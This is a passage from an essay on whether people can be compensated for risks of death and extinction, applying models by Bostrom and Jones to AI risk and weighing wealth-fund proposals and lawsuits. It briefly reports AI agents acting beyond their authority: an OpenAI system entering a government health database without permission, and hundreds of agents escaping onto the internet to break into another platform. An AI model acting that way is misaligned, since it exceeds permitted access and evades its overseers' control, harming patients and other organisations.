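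His argument is clearest when somebody is certain to die. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff credits the economist Michael Jones-Lee with a proposal to distinguish anonymous lives from statistical ones. The tunnel has an anonymous victim, a definite person whose name nobody knows. If 10,000 factory workers each face an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of death in a year, there may be no victim, so their employer cannot say in advance that one of them would refuse. But this difference fades as the numbers grow, because a year without a death is practically impossible among a million such workers.

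Jones-Lee himself attacked the assumption that money is worthless to the dying. In a passage Linnerooth quotes, he points out that people who care about their dependants and can leave them money will value it even if they are about to die. This is an exception to the rule that death cannot be compensated, because an inheritance serves a goal the dead person had. Linnerooth accepts the point but doubts how widely it applies, since a family may need a parent's care more than the parent's money.

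Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, imagines a person who has $25,000 to spend, carries life insurance worth three times that, and accepts small risks at a rate of $5 million per expected death. To be indifferent between living and dying, this person would want another $67.5 million to leave to heirs. Jones-Lee is therefore right that a finite sum can exist, but in this example it is more than thirteen times the $5 million rate for small risks.

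Feldman also finds that people who care more about their heirs ask for less money to take a small risk. In one version of his example, doubling the concern for heirs lowers the rate from $1 million to $400,000 per expected death. This rate is a poor guide to how bad a death would be, because devoted parents would be paid less than others for the same risk.

### The price of a large risk

Feldman's $67.5 million exists partly because his formula lets the satisfaction from money grow without limit. The same assumption matters for people who take a large risk to their own lives with no thought of heirs. Let u(x) be the utility of being alive with x to spend over a lifetime, and let death have a utility of 0. Someone who has w to spend, and receives a payment c for a risk p of dying, is exactly as well off as before if

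(1 − p)u(w + c) = u(w)

The left side is the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of a richer life. Death adds nothing to it, because its utility is 0. To find c, we need a formula for u. Measure spending so that w = 1, and assume that u(1) = 6. Two formulas that fit are

u(x) = 7 − 1/x

u(x) = 6 + ln x

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10 per cent risk, the utility of surviving has to rise to 6/0.9, or about 6.67. Under the formula 7 − 1/x, this means that 1/x must fall to a third, so spending must triple. Under 6 + ln x, the logarithm must reach 0.67, so spending must rise by about 95 per cent.

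The table converts the results into dollars for someone with $2 million to spend over a lifetime. For very small risks, both formulas give a rate of $12 million per expected death, which is close to recent estimates based on American wages. The second column shows what people would receive if that rate held for every risk.

| Risk of death | At a constant rate | With u = 7 − 1/x | With u = 6 + ln x |
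|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 1% | $120,000 | $129,000 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $4 million | $1.9 million |
| 14% | $1.7 million | $84 million | $3.3 million |
| 20% | $2.4 million | no sum is enough | $7 million |
| 50% | $6 million | no sum is enough | $805 million |
| 100% | $12 million | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

With the utility function 7 − 1/x, no payment can compensate for a risk of 1/7 (about 14 per cent) or more. Utility stays below 7 however rich the person becomes, so money can add less than 1 to a life already worth 6. Accepting the risk therefore means staking 6 to gain less than 1, which is a loss on average when the chance of losing is at least one in seven.

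Under the other formula, some payment is always enough unless death is certain, because the logarithm rises without limit. But it rises ever more slowly, so the payment soon exceeds what anyone has. At a 75 per cent risk of death, it would be about $130 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

The difference depends on whether more money can keep improving a life without limit. We can hardly learn this from wage studies, because at a risk of 1 in 10,000 the two payments differ by less than a dollar. An economist with data only from ordinary jobs could not tell whether a worker would accept a 20 per cent risk for $7 million or refuse it at any price.

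The ceiling also depends on how well off people already are. Under 7 − 1/x, someone with $1 million to spend instead of $2 million starts from a utility of 5 and has a ceiling of 2/7, or about 29 per cent. An employer could therefore hire the poorer person for some risks that the richer one would refuse at any price.

Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, warns against using these payments to measure how bad a risk is. He holds that the badness of a risk of death is proportional to its probability. The expected number of deaths is one whether ten people each face a 10 per cent risk or 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk. Yet under the formula 7 − 1/x, the ten would need $40 million in total and the 10,000 would need $12 million. Broome attributes the gap to money being worth less to people who may not live to spend it. He thinks it fairer to spread a risk widely than to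 concentrate it on a few people, but says the size of the payments has nothing to do with fairness.

### When everyone loses at once

Compensation schemes usually rely on most people escaping harm. Jeb, the farmer who lost an arm, is one of ten million people who live under flight paths. If each of them ran their one-in-a-million risk independently every year, a $10 million pool could pay every victim in full in all but about one year in 600.

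Now suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance of a single accident that injures all ten million people. Each person's risk is the same as before, and the average cost is still $5 million a year. But if the accident happens, the pool will owe each person $500,000, or $5 trillion in total, which is a million years of contributions at that rate. Because this risk is correlated, everyone is injured at once and no uninjured people are left to fund the payments.

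Insurers cope with some correlated risks by spreading them over a larger area. If an earthquake ruins a city, insurers on other continents can pay to rebuild it. This gets harder as a disaster covers more of the world, and at some point money stops helping. If a huge volcanic eruption destroyed most of the world's harvest, a compensation fund could bid up the price of the remaining food but could not feed everyone. Stored grain would be more useful, but it would prevent hunger rather than compensate people for it.

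A company could still pay everyone 50 cents a year for exposure to a correlated risk. But pooling those payments, as Nozick suggested, would no longer insure anyone, and if the harm occurred, all ten million people would end up as badly off as Jeb.

### When nobody is left to pay or to be paid

A large disaster can bankrupt whoever caused it. A company with $10 billion in assets loses everything in an accident that does $10 billion of damage, and no more than that in one that does $10 trillion. Victims of the larger accident would go mostly uncompensated, and the company has little financial reason to spend more on preventing it than on preventing the smaller one.

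Human extinction would leave nobody to receive a payment. After an ordinary death, there are usually relatives, an estate, and a court that can order somebody to pay. Extinction also removes the exception that Jones-Lee found, because an inheritance is worthless to a parent whose children would die on the same day. If extra spending can improve life only up to a limit, some level of extinction risk would be too high for any payment to make worthwhile, even for people who care mainly about their families.

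Compensation for an accident that would kill everybody has to be paid in advance, early enough for people to enjoy it. This is not much of an obstacle if the risk is small. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, people will almost certainly live to spend the money. Someone who would accept $1,200 for that chance of dying at work has no obvious selfish reason to ask for more when the same chance comes from an accident that would kill everybody. But most people also want their children, their country or their life's work to outlast them, so they might reasonably ask for much more money or refuse altogether.

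### People who do not exist yet

Some hazards will harm people who are not yet born, such as those who live near a waste repository centuries from now. Nobody can ask them whether they accept the risk. People alive today can set money aside for them, and at 2 per cent interest a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $52,000 in 200 years. But some institution has to guard the fund for all that time without spending it.

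Money may also be the wrong kind of thing to make up for some losses. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock (2021) argues that a homeland is irreplaceable because it has historical and personal value and is sacred. Madock suggests that the concept of compensation may fail when people lose one. A fund could buy the descendants of displaced people houses elsewhere, but it could not give them the place where their ancestors lived.

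Full compensation is hard even to define for people in the distant future. Compensation is usually considered full if it leaves people no worse off than they would have been without the hazard. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so, after a few generations, who is born. A woman born beside the repository in 2250 might never have existed if the town had refused it. If her life is worth living, she is no worse off than she would otherwise have been. The usual standard then implies that nobody owes her anything, even if the waste makes her ill. That seems wrong, which is a reason to ask instead whether what we leave future people lets them live safely.

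Extinction raises a different problem, because the people it would prevent from being born could never be compensated. Payments to everyone now alive could cover only what living people stand to lose. Some philosophers think the absence of later generations would be by far the worst part of extinction, while others deny that anyone can be deprived of a life that never begins.

In his 2022 lecture, Broome counts only the wellbeing of individual people. He grants that the human species may have some value beyond that, in which case his method would miss part of what is bad about extinction. That part would then remain uncompensated even if everyone alive accepted a payment and was satisfied with it.

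### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in one sense, since nobody can get back time that has passed. A useful account therefore has to pick out the losses that deserve special care. Candidates include losing things that money cannot replace, as Goodin also argues, and losing the chance to change one's mind after learning more. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes that when regulators do not know how likely or serious an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

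The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of keeping options open in 1974. Suppose a company offers a town $10 million, which is all that a dam would earn, for the right to flood a valley where a rare plant grows. The untouched valley is worth $16 million to the town if the plant yields a medicine and nothing if it doesn't. Botanists think the two outcomes are equally likely, so the valley is worth $8 million on average, and the offer looks like more than full compensation.

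However, the botanists will know the answer in a year, when the company could still pay $9 million. If the town waits, it has an even chance of keeping a valley worth $16 million or selling a worthless one for $9 million, which averages $12.5 million. The town should therefore ask for at least $12.5 million to let the company flood the valley today, which is more than the company can afford. An offer based on the average value of the untouched valley leaves out the value of being able to decide later.

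People who accept an irreversible hazard have to get the terms right at the start, when they know the least about it. Most other bargains about risk can be changed or ended later. For example, a logger who discovers that the work is more dangerous than he thought can ask for a raise or quit.

Waiting is worthwhile only if someone is likely to learn something useful before it is too late. If the botanists had no prospect of finding an answer, the town would do better to take the $10 million at once. Sunstein emphasises that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. If the dam would power a hospital, patients might die during the year of delay. Irreversibility is a reason to count a harm at its full value, including the value of keeping options open, but it does not always justify caution.

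### Whether such risks may ever be taken

Since nothing can compensate people for being dead, it is tempting to conclude that nobody may put them at risk of death. But this runs together three separate claims:

- Nobody can compensate people for such a harm after it has happened.
- Nobody can compensate people beforehand for a small chance of it.
- Nobody may ever create such a chance.

Death cannot be compensated afterwards, except by providing what the dead person wanted for others. But a small chance of death can be compensated beforehand. Under the same equation, no payment is enough for certain death, but $1,200 is enough for a risk of 1 in 10,000, because in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the person lives to spend the money. Broome is right that anyone who dies ends up worse off despite the payment. But the payment was for taking the risk, and it can fully compensate for that even though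 it does not compensate for the death.

Judging risks only by what happens to their victims would also bring back the problem of paralysis. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, points out that it would then be wrong even to go to sleep. Sleeping through a telemarketer's call has a tiny chance of causing the telemarketer to go home early and be struck by lightning on the way.

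Like the ex ante contractualists, Morgan-Knapp asks what people could accept before anyone knows who will be hurt. Even then, people who expect to lose overall can object. He uses himself as an example, as a homeowner who would face the risks of nearby gas drilling without earning anything from it.

People cannot always be compensated in advance. Future people cannot be paid now because they do not exist yet, and a living person may face a risk above the ceiling in the table. Neither obstacle follows from the fact that money is useless to the dead.

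Taking a risk may still be permissible even when the harm cannot be compensated either before or after it occurs, because ordinary practice does not require full compensation for every permissible risk. An ambulance driver rushing to a heart attack might hit a pedestrian, but nobody thinks the driver must first pay every pedestrian on the route. Goodin allows that a policy can be legitimate for other reasons when no adequate compensation is available. He also leaves open whether people may impose risks of irreplaceable losses, as opposed to deliberately inflicting those losses.

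A strict ban on creating any risk of extinction could make extinction more likely. Suppose an asteroid has a 1-in-100 chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. Engineers can reliably push it away, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the attempt will steer it into the Earth when it would otherwise have missed. The ban would forbid the attempt and leave everyone with a risk 10,000 times greater. The engineers don't have to pay anyone for the risk they add, because they are trying to save the same people who bear it. A company that created the same one-in-a-million risk to make cheaper electricity would need a different justification.

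## Whether AI's promised benefits count as compensation in advance

The electricity company might reply that everyone it endangers also gets the cheap electricity. AI developers can give a similar answer, and they promise much larger benefits. The people AI endangers also stand to gain cures for diseases, greater wealth and cheap expert help. If those gains outweigh the danger, perhaps they already compensate people for the risk, and nobody owes those people money.

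### The claim that the technology pays for its own danger

Developers rarely call these benefits compensation, but often talk about both the benefits and the danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of medical progress into five or ten. A year later he put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Anthropic and four other developers.

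OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas meant to ensure that advanced AI "benefits everyone". When the company published them in April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named cyberattacks and biological weapons as the two most immediate dangers, according to The Next Web (2026).

Nobody asked most people whether they wanted this exchange, so the benefits would have to replace their consent. The argument would go roughly as follows:

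1. Advanced AI puts nearly everyone at some risk of serious harm.
2. It also gives nearly everyone large benefits, or soon will.
3. By each person's own reckoning, the benefits are worth more than the risk.
4. So everyone has full compensation for the risk.

The argument is appealing partly because the main benefit is of the same kind as the main loss. A cure for heart disease gives people more years of life in exchange for a risk to the years they already have. Goodin objected to compensating people with a different kind of good from the one they lost, such as consoling a widow with a cruise, and extra money may improve a life only up to a limit.

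### Bostrom's estimate for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed argument for the third step. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. The patient may die in surgery but will die fairly soon without it. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

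His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and could expect to live for another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If medicine adds only 20 years to the original 40, the launch raises life expectancy only when the risk is below 33 per cent. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy at any risk below 67 per cent.

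Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent. The world should then wait a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent. Once the risk reaches 19 per cent, another year of work would lower it by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, and most of them would have survived the launch.

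Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, for example by letting people care less about distant years and by assuming that safety work goes fastest just after a superintelligent system first exists, when researchers can test it directly. In many versions, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

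### Problems with the estimate

The timing formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which produces an average of 40 remaining years of life. In reality, deaths are concentrated in old age, and Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With that rate in the formula, and the same pace of safety work, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6 per cent instead of 19. Someone starting from a 20 per cent risk should then wait roughly a decade rather than eight months.

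An average also doesn't show who gains. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the simplest test, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. If nobody could know who would survive, each person might still think the gamble worth taking. But if the survivors would all be citizens of the country that built the system, everyone else would die so that those citizens could live longer. Bostrom sets aside such questions, along with the extra profits that developers might make.

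He also counts only people who are alive today, which suits a question about compensation but leaves out the loss of later generations.

### Whether the benefits reach the people at risk

A catastrophe that killed everyone would affect people who had never used a computer. Roughly a quarter of the world's population has no internet access and so cannot use a free chatbot, but an engineered virus could still kill them. Lesser harms also reach people who have gained nothing from AI. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI system got into an Australian government health database without permission. A breach like this can affect patients whether or not they have ever used ChatGPT.

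New medicines could spread much more widely than chatbots, as vaccines and antibiotics have, but they may spread slowly. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them could not get them for years, and millions died in the meantime. Bostrom argues that the poor and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, because the lives they would be risking are shorter and harder. They will gain this much only if somebody makes sure they get the treatments.

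### Whether the benefits come before the danger

A logger can spend this month's hazard pay before next month's accident. Some benefits of AI also come before any harm. A student who got free help with algebra last night keeps what she learned, even if AI causes harm next year.

The cures in Bostrom's model come only after a successful launch, so people would get them only if they survived it. The cures would therefore be a reward for surviving the risk rather than ex ante compensation. A courier who gets his fee only if he comes back alive may still have accepted a good bet. But unlike people exposed to the launch, he chose the risk and is certain to be paid if he survives.

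People could also survive the launch without receiving its benefits. Suppose new medicine would add 20 years to a life, but only half of the survivors ever receive it. Average life expectancy after a safe launch is then 50 years, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 33 to 20 per cent. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then spread around the world. In his main model, the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

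### Whether anyone owes the benefits

A worker can sue an employer who promised an extra $1,000 for dangerous work and didn't pay it, but nobody can sue an AI developer for failing to cure Alzheimer's disease. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund whose returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI calls its policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion. A company that offers a free chatbot can usually start charging for it or withdraw it.

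An uncertain benefit can still be worth something, as a lottery ticket is. But the holder of a winning ticket has a right to the prize, while people who live through a risky period of AI development have no right to a share of what it produces. Their hopes of benefiting may be reasonable, and may be a good reason to support the technology, but a developer cannot count those hopes toward any compensation it owes them for the risk.

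### What people would accept

Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent comes from treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. More generally, if a person thinks life after a successful launch would be k times as good as the life they now expect, they should accept a risk of at most 1 − 1/k. That limit is 50 per cent for someone who thinks life would be twice as good, and 9 per cent for someone who thinks it would be a tenth better.

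Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. A person who valued every year equally would be indifferent to the flip, so most people apparently give later years less weight. Bostrom allows for this with a correction from health economics. On its own, the correction makes 1,400 years of life about 14 times as good as 40, which lowers the limit on acceptable risk only to 93 per cent. Wanting to see your children grow up or human history continue could lower it much further.

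The limit also varies with age. If a successful launch would add 20 years to anyone's life, a woman who expects to live another 10 years should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, while her grandson, who expects another 60, should accept no more than 25 per cent. A 50 per cent risk would be acceptable for her but far too high for him. Bostrom notes that she might prefer to wait for his sake, and he might prefer to hurry for hers.

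The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring speed, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In Bostrom's models, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so Häggström is rejecting a trade-off that should favour him more than most people.

Surveys could test how common his view is, but researchers seldom ask people how much AI risk they would accept, or in return for what. They more often ask how large people think the risk is. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence. After the event, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70 per cent for the chance that unimpeded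 AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity. These people had chosen to attend, and Soares is one of the book's authors, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. It also does not show how much risk this audience would accept in return for a cure for cancer.

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked people whether they would accept a risk from using AI in legal disputes and had them explain how they weighed it against the benefits. Respondents rated the severity of that risk at about 3 out of 5, so their answers do not show what benefits they would accept in return for a chance of extinction.

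Other polls ask about the payment without mentioning the risk. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock. Some may consider this fair compensation for the danger. Others may expect the danger to come anyway and want something in return, or may think the companies are too rich. A more useful survey would offer people a stated risk and benefit together and let them turn down both.

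### Whether people can refuse

Anyone can cancel a ChatGPT subscription, but cancelling does not make an AI-designed virus any less likely to infect them. People who refuse the benefits are therefore worse off than people who take them, which puts pressure on everyone to accept. Accepting can also add to the danger, since subscriptions help pay for the next, more capable model. Someone who uses AI every day may gain on balance and still object, like the man with the broken arm in Shiffrin's story of the gold, that nobody asked for their consent to the risk.

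Some people have tried to refuse on everyone's behalf. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger. It also describes a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's platform.

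The groups are asking for an injunction rather than money, so a larger dividend would not give them what they want. They do not represent the whole public, and a court may well reject their case. But a developer can hardly claim that nobody would object to the exchange when some people are suing to stop it.

Other plaintiffs have complained of the opposite. In a September antitrust lawsuit, they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, and claimed that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Two workers who disagree about danger can take different jobs, but these two groups of plaintiffs have to live with the same pace of AI development.

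### Developers' employees and everyone else

The people who build advanced AI come much closer to meeting Shrader-Frechette's conditions for consent than most workers in dangerous jobs. They know a great deal about the risk, they are well paid, employers compete to hire them, and they can leave. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in a widely read post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that spread online that week as millions of people, apparently including many of the researchers' neighbours, learned that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

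Even for employees, the salary is not really hazard pay for the risk of extinction. A researcher who leaves an AI company to run a bakery faces practically the same chance of an AI catastrophe as before, but no longer gets the salary or new shares. Developers must pay enough to attract people to the work, but that doesn't require compensating them for a risk they would face in any other job.

An employee who accepts the risk accepts it only for himself. A test pilot can agree to fly an unreliable plane, but he cannot agree on behalf of the people in the houses below.

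### Free models, windfall pledges and dividends

Several schemes would make the general promise of benefits more definite. Of these, only free access to AI models had given people anything by early December 2026.

| Scheme | Who would benefit | What still has to happen | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access to models | People online wherever a company offers it | Nothing | A service, but no money |
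| Windfall Clause | Potentially everyone | Developers sign it and then make enormous profits | Nothing |
| Altman's 5% stake | The American public | Companies and the government agree | Nothing |
| Sanders's 50% stake | Everyone in the United States | Congress passes the bill | Nothing |
| Byrne's dividend fund | The British public | The government adopts it | Nothing |

Free access to AI tools arrives before any catastrophe, and many people find it valuable. But companies do not owe it to anyone and have commercial reasons to offer it, such as attracting future subscribers. In this respect it resembles a shop's free samples, which do not compensate customers for anything.

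The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a pledge by an AI developer to give away part of any extremely large future profits. In one version, a company pays nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, or roughly $130 billion, and 1 per cent on profits above that level. The rate rises to 50 per cent on profits above 10 per cent of world output. A company that made $200 billion would owe $700 million, or about nine cents for each person on Earth.

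Unlike OpenAI's policy ideas, the pledge would bind any developer that signed it. It could also help people in every country. But the large payments would begin only after a company had built something powerful enough to earn those profits, so people would face much of the danger first. No leading developer is publicly known to have signed.

In June 2026, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing American senator, introduced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5 per cent would give everyone in the United States more than $1,000.

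The payments could start before any catastrophe, and the law would specify who received them. But the roughly 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States would get nothing, although they would face the same risk of extinction. If the fund divided the same money among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $43 a year.

Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to American public funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). If the same companies took part at the valuations Sanders used, the same payout rate would give each American about $100 a year. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump also likes the general idea and talked of giving the public "a partnership in this revolution". The next day, *Trump eyes public stake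 in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance said Trump would rather give people a stake than cash.

The British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*. Supporters of such funds often mention Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind funds like Alaska's. An oil field's value depends mainly on how much oil it holds and the price of oil, while a leading AI company could lose its customers to a competitor within a few years.

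Sanders's bill would pay the public for the risk and, unlike the other schemes, would also give it some power to refuse that risk, although a seven-member commission would use that power on everyone's behalf. The commission would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions that it thought would hurt Americans.

The payments could make the commission reluctant to pause AI development, because a long pause might halve the companies' share prices and would probably shrink the $1,000 cheques too. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Some Swiss villagers may have suspected a similar motive when the government offered them money to accept nuclear waste. An independent safety regulator whose budget did not depend on AI profits would reduce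 this conflict of interest.

### Progress, delay and elected governments

Defenders of AI can reply that no major technology has ever had everyone's consent. Waiting for unanimous agreement on cars or electricity would have kept people poor and killed many of them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI needs every person's permission, since that demand would bring back the problem of paralysis. But it defends AI by its overall benefits, and people can accept that defence without believing that anyone has been compensated. Developers would still have a lot to prove under Hansson's condition that a system of risks be equitable and benefit each person exposed.

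Cars killed people a few at a time, which let governments learn from the accidents, require driving tests and seat belts, and set speed limits. The record of earlier technologies is therefore most reassuring about AI harms small enough to learn from, and gives less reason to accept a risk of extinction.

Bostrom replies that delaying superintelligence also leads to deaths, since about 62 million people die each year and some of them might have lived if it had come sooner. This answers part of Shiffrin's objection, because a dying patient needs rescue, unlike the comfortable islanders in Shiffrin's example who had gold dropped on them. However, a surgeon may presume consent only when the patient cannot answer. Most of the people in Bostrom's comparison can answer, and some are asking courts to stop AI development.

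Whether delay saves lives on balance depends on how much safer it makes the launch. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point prevents about 82 million deaths on average among people alive now. A year's delay that achieved this would save more lives than it lost, even if superintelligence could have prevented every death that year. A delay that did not improve safety would only leave more people to die of old age and disease. This argument therefore supports pausing when there is useful safety work to do, whether or not the public has received anything for the risk.

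Perhaps an elected government can accept the risk for its citizens, as governments do when they approve airports and nuclear plants. This is the most promising way to decide about a danger that people cannot individually accept or refuse. Citizens can also vote the government out if it breaks its promises about the benefits.

The United States has not clearly made such a decision. Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Congress had not regulated the technology when the Democrats won control of the legislature in November 2026, as Swenson reports. A legislature may fail to act because it is divided, badly informed or busy with something else, so its inaction is poor evidence that voters have accepted a particular risk in return for particular benefits. A law that limited the risk and guaranteed people a share of the gains would be much better evidence. Even with such a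 law, American voters could not accept the risk on behalf of people in other countries, who cannot vote in American elections.

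## What paying for AI risk in advance would cost, and who would pay

A law that paid people for the danger of AI would have to set an amount. American agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, compensation for a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would be $100,000 a person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans.

| Risk of death | Each American | All Americans | Everyone in the world, adjusted for income |
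|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $3.4 billion | $14 billion |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | $14 trillion |
| 1% | $100,000 | $34 trillion | $140 trillion |
| 10% | $1 million | $340 trillion | $1,400 trillion |

The last column assumes that the value people put on their safety rises in proportion to their income. Ten million dollars is about 110 times American output per person, so the same multiple of world output per person is about $1.75 million. With this adjustment, someone who earns a tenth as much as the average American would get $10,000 for a 1 per cent risk of death instead of $100,000. Paying all 8.2 billion people the American rate of $100,000 would cost $820 trillion, more than six times what the world produces in a year.

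The American bill for a 1 per cent risk, about $34 trillion, is more than the country produces in a year. Gilson (2026) puts 1 per cent of national output at more than $310 billion, which implies annual output of about $31 trillion. A developer with $100 billion in annual revenue would need 340 years to pay the bill, even if it spent all its revenue on it. Senator Sanders's office valued half the stock of the largest AI companies at about $7 trillion, so all of their stock would cover about two-fifths of the bill.

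### Where the multiplication stops working

The straight-line method is reasonable for a risk of 0.1 per cent and nearly so for 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the equation for large risks gives payments 1.6 to 3.3 times larger, and above about 14 per cent, no payment may be enough. The bottom row of the table is therefore too low, perhaps by hundreds of trillions of dollars.

The method also requires somebody else to pay. If the government taxed every American $100,000 and then paid it back, it would compensate no one. The money has to come from the people who create the risk or profit from it. Giving everyone more than a year's income at once would mostly push up prices, unless AI had already increased the supply of goods and services. Spreading the payment over 20 years would reduce it to $5,000 a person each year, or about 5 per cent of national output.

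### Whether growth could cover the bill

Developers can reply that AI will make people rich enough to make up for the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much extinction risk faster growth would be worth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, less than the 10 per cent they gain. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

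How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones writes the utility of consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where ū is a constant and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. At γ = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm, and at γ = 2 it is the one that earlier put a ceiling on acceptable risks. With the logarithm, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached 33 per cent. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it costs more than the growth is worth from the start, and they should never begin.

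In his second model, the only risk comes at launch, and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth fully compensates people for a risk of at most about 7 per cent. Halving the death rate is worth far more, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra money does. When Jones hardly discounts the future, the cutoff for an AI that brings both infinite consumption and a halved death rate rises above 90 per cent. But his measure then gives great weight to people not yet born, whose gains do not compensate anyone alive today.

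In the models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk. He leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

Under his formulas, a company that made people richer would have to pay them more for the next risk, which is awkward for developers who hope to pay off the debt through growth. If AI doubled everyone's consumption, the payment people would want for a further small risk would more than double with logarithmic utility and more than quadruple with γ = 2.

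### What prevention is worth

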